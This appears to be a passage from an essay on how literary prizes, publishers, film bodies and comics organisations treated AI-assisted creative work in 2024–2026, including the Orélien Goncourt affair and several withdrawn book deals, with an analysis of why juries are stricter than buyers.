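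Authors and fans complained that SFWA had taken only a partial stand against AI, and it amended the rules within hours. The new rules, set out by SFWA's president, Ristau, in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards (NEW!)*, disqualify any work whose author used a language model "at any point during the writing process". SFWA later apologised for the distress it had caused.

The first version let voters weigh a writer's use of AI against the book's merits, but the second does not, however good the book is. The critics evidently either did not trust other voters to reject AI work or thought the question should not be put to a vote. Many were writers who might compete for the prize, so readers with no career at stake might have been happy with the first version.

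The publishing expert Jane Friedman takes the opposite view and would rather "judge based on output, not process". A memoirist who quotes her in Fortune (2026) entered a book made with AI for an award from the Independent Book Publishers Association, which did not restrict such work. Three judges read the book and its disclosure of AI use, and gave it a medal. One medal is little evidence of what most judges would do, but it shows that some will reward a book they know was made with AI.

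### A bestseller loses its place on the Goncourt list

In a French case from autumn 2026, sales figures show what readers did in the same week that a jury rejected a book. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") is a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien about a migrant's journey from Haiti to Quebec. Boréal published it in Quebec and Grasset in France. *In France, the Publishing Industry Endures an Autumn of Discontent* (Snaije, 2026) reports that critics and readers raved about the novel, that it was considered for at least five major prizes, and that publishers in more than 20 countries bought translation rights.

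On 21 September the novel won a prize from the retail chain Fnac. Hours later an anonymous account on X accused Orélien of writing almost all of it with AI. An analysis by Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, then supported the accusation. Pangram's developer expressed no doubt that the novel contained AI text, but accepted that its statistical method leaves some uncertainty, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). Orélien denied the accusation.

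The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's most famous literary prize, removed the book from its list of sixteen novels on 25 September. It called the novel "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence" and said it wanted to promote literature written by women and men. The jurors had thought the novel good enough to list a few weeks earlier, and the text had not changed. Their stated objection was to how it was made. They may also have lost trust in Orélien because he was facing accusations of plagiarism over earlier writing, some of which he later admitted.

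French readers kept buying the book. It sold 12,506 printed copies in the week before the accusation and 18,254 from 21 to 27 September, a 46 percent rise that made it the country's best-selling novel. Noovo Info's *Les ventes du roman de Thélyson Orélien en hausse après la polémique* (2026) quotes an unnamed publishing executive who said sales had already been growing every week, so the effect of the dispute is hard to measure. The Fnac prize must have helped too.

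Sales might have risen more without the accusation. Some buyers had probably not heard about it, and others may have believed Orélien's denial. Still, sales should have fallen if most potential readers had believed the accusation and refused on principle to read AI fiction. The headline of RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026) quotes another explanation, that nobody cares how a good book was written. The sales figures are consistent with that view, but also with curiosity about a scandal.

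Boréal cut ties with Orélien on 21 October and said it would not reprint the novel. It said he had used AI in the writing process despite repeatedly assuring the company that he had not, according to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). An outside analysis had found traces of AI in the data attached to some of his files. But Boréal could not determine exactly how he had used it and thought there might never be a definite answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). Orélien says he used AI only for research and wrote the book himself.

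The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027. It said that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). As with *Big Walk*, it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the use of AI rather than the failure to disclose it. A publisher has more reason than a player to resent that failure, because it sells the book under its own name and has to answer for what the author told it.

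Philippe Jaenada won the Goncourt on 3 November for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*. Almost immediately, he admitted that he had used AI while writing the book and that it contained one AI-written sentence. Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026) reports that he wanted to play with the reader, and Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) reports that he described his use as limited and playful. Snaije reports that the response was muted compared with the response to Orélien, and that this raised questions about a racial double standard, since Jaenada is white and Orélien is Black.

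The two cases differ in other ways that could explain the response. Jaenada volunteered that one sentence was AI text, whereas Orélien was accused of using AI for most of a novel and denied it. If these differences mattered, most French critics evidently think a little AI text is less bad than a lot. But the differences don't explain why people tested Orélien's book. Running every novel on the list through the same detector would have been fairer and would have shown how often it flagged books nobody suspected.

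### Publishers that withdraw a book

Readers' complaints about quality came first with *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard about a woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. Ballard self-published it in February 2025. Early readers gave it good reviews, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Hachette published it in Britain that autumn. Then readers began to complain about the prose and a lack of depth. One was "quite certain" that ChatGPT had written it, according to Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*.

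Hachette had planned an American edition of Ballard's book for spring 2026 but withdrew it in March, soon after the New York Times showed the publisher evidence of AI use. Ballard denied using AI herself and blamed an acquaintance she had hired to work on the text. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), readers had been raising concerns for months. Hachette must have known by then that some people found the writing poor, but it acted only after seeing evidence of AI use, so its decision depended on how the book was made.

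Fourteen bidders competed for the first crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas. Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won with a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million. The deal collapsed on 29 July 2026, and poor quality cannot explain why, given how many bidders had wanted the book. Falade's agent said the agency could no longer substantiate what Falade had told it about AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Falade insisted that the story and its voice were his, and offered dated drafts, notes and messages as proof.

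The publisher's worry seems to have been partly legal. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026) says that doubts about the manuscript's authenticity raised concerns about copyright. Copyright might not cover the parts that AI generated, as with Jason Allen's picture. If AI had written most of Falade's novel, Minotaur might have paid $2.4 million for a book it could not stop others from copying and selling.

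This process objection is unusual because Minotaur could hold it while believing that AI fiction is beautiful and harms nobody, and because it would disappear if the law changed. A publisher's decision to drop a book suspected of AI use is therefore weak evidence of what publishers think AI does to art. It is weaker evidence of what readers think, since they do not need to own the copyright to enjoy the story.

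Authors can lose a deal without proof that they used AI. In November 2026 another new novelist, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, denied using it after her agent reportedly dropped her, and offered drafts, handwritten notes and research as evidence, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Such disputes also give authors a reason to hide their use of AI. Entangled Text reports that Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose that they use it.

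### Film, television and advertising

Film and television organisations have mostly set conditions on AI instead of banning it. The Writers Guild of America's contract, won after its 2023 strike, stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, but lets writers use it if the studio agrees. Under the rules for the Oscars held in March 2026, AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. Voters were to consider how central a human was to the creative work, which is close to Denis Dutton's question about what the artist achieved.

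The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, adopted that wording after a dispute over *The Brutalist*, a drama about a Hungarian architect. In January 2025 the film's editor revealed that he had used AI to correct Hungarian vowels in lines spoken by Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. Some people online said Brody should be disqualified from the best actor award, but he won it two months later. His win suggests that enough voters thought the correction was too small to matter or that the rest of his performance deserved the prize anyway.

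Cinemagoers were similarly forgiving of *Late Night with the Devil*, a horror film set on a 1970s talk show. Shortly before its American release in March 2024, its directors admitted that they had used AI for three still images, and some viewers called for a boycott. The film still had the best opening weekend in the history of its distributor, IFC Films, though it might have done even better without the images.

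The makers of *Pluribus*, a science fiction series that began on Apple TV in November 2025, treated human work as a selling point by including the line "This show was made by humans" in the credits. Apple later said *Pluribus* had become the service's most-watched series. The line can't explain much of the show's popularity, since viewers see it after they have watched an episode, and the show's creator, Vince Gilligan, was already famous for *Breaking Bad*.

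In November 2024 Coca-Cola released an AI-generated version of its 1995 Christmas advertisement, in which red lorries drive through the snow. Critics called it soulless and pointed out lorries that seemed to glide over the road. Alex Hirsch, creator of the cartoon *Gravity Falls*, joked that the drink was red because it contained the blood of out-of-work artists. His complaint was about jobs, so better animation would not have resolved it.

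System1, which tests advertisements on the public, gave the advertisement 5.9 stars, its highest score. The score is a prediction of how well an advertisement will help the brand grow, based on how it makes people feel. Many of the viewers may not have noticed or thought about AI, and the lorries and music were already familiar from decades of Christmases. The score is therefore good evidence that the film worked as an advertisement, but it does not measure how the same people would have felt after hearing Hirsch's complaint.

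Coca-Cola released another AI-generated Christmas advertisement in 2025, so it evidently did not think the criticism had done it much harm. It had less to fear than a publisher does, because few people buy a soft drink for its advertising, and someone who hates the advertisement has to give up a drink they like to protest.

### Comics

Protests by comics artists led San Diego Comic-Con, the largest American comics convention, to ban anything made wholly or partly with AI from its art show in January 2026. Until then, the show had allowed AI images that were labelled and not for sale. TechCrunch's *Science fiction writers, Comic-Con say goodbye to AI* groups the decision with those of Bandcamp and the SFWA.

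The old rule already addressed two common complaints by requiring a label, which prevented deception, and banning sales, which kept AI images from taking sales from artists in the show. Protesters still wanted the images removed. Some may have resented competing with them for wall space, but others must have had an objection unrelated to deception or lost sales, such as the use of artists' work in training or the wish to reserve an art show for human artists.

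Jim Lee, the president of DC, which publishes Superman and Batman, told New York Comic Con in October 2025 that DC would not support AI-generated stories or artwork, "not now, not ever", as long as he and the general manager, Anne DePies, were in charge. He argued that AI does not feel or dream, which is an objection to how the work is made. He also argued that people recoil from what seems fake. Scott Alexander's test counts against that prediction, because people who hated AI art often loved AI pictures that they thought were made by humans.

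DC also had business reasons to refuse. Its parent company was suing Midjourney at the time over pictures of DC's characters, and a publisher that depends on its characters has as much reason as Minotaur to avoid art it might be unable to protect. Lee was also speaking at a comics convention, where many fans draw or hope to, so his audience was likely to cheer.

In May 2023, readers of Naver Webtoon, a large South Korean comics site, gave a new series very low ratings because they thought its art looked AI-generated. The studio replied that it had used AI only to touch up the drawings. Readers had noticed odd details, such as objects that changed shape between panels, so the ratings could reflect poor quality as well as opposition to AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether comics readers would reject AI art that they could not recognise as AI-generated.

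### What the rules forbid

The rules differ mainly in how much AI they allow. The table shows how they apply to three imaginary works, assuming each is excellent and its maker is honest.

| Rule | AI made the whole work | AI made one small part | AI only suggested ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula Awards | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Comic-Con art show | Barred | Barred | Not stated |
| "Human Authored" mark | Barred | Allowed if trifling | Allowed if very general |
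| Bandcamp | Barred | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Oscars, March 2026 | No outright ban | Allowed | Allowed |

The one AI-generated sentence in Jaenada's novel would disqualify it from the Nebulas, but the book might well qualify for the Authors Guild's mark. All these rules except the Oscars' exclude fully AI-generated work because of how it was made, regardless of its quality.

An organisation can have such a rule and still be worried mainly about quality. Deezer was receiving about 50,000 AI songs a day in late 2025, too many for anyone to listen to them all and find the good ones. If most are poor, refusing all of them saves time and loses little. This may have been Bandcamp's motive, even though it gave a different reason. It is less likely to have been the Goncourt's, because the jurors had already read Orélien's novel and admired it.

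### Why juries and publishers are stricter than buyers

Juries and publishers lose less than readers do by refusing AI work. The Académie Goncourt still had fifteen novels to choose from after it removed Orélien's, whereas a reader who refused the book would have missed a story everyone was talking about. A jury that honours AI work also risks its reputation, which is most of what it has to offer, while a reader can read the same novel in public without being thought less of.

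Many of these organisations also answer to people who make art for a living. Writers vote for the Nebulas and fund the Authors Guild, and Comic-Con needs artists to fill its show. These writers and artists have more to lose from AI than the audience does, and probably know more about how developers trained it. This could explain why film is the exception. The Academy's members include many artists, but also producers and effects specialists who have worked with computers for decades, and few of them could be sure that nobody had used an AI tool on their own films.

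Audiences may be less tolerant of AI art than their purchases suggest. The Velvet Sundown's early listeners did not know the music was AI-generated, and Coca-Cola's viewers were judging a familiar advertisement. Forty percent of the streaming users in Deezer's survey said they would refuse AI music without hearing it, a position as strict as Bandcamp's policy. They may not act on this, since the readers in Abel and Johnson's study did not act on a similar preference. But most of them have never had to choose, because apart from Deezer's tags, few songs, films or books carry a label saying whether AI was used.
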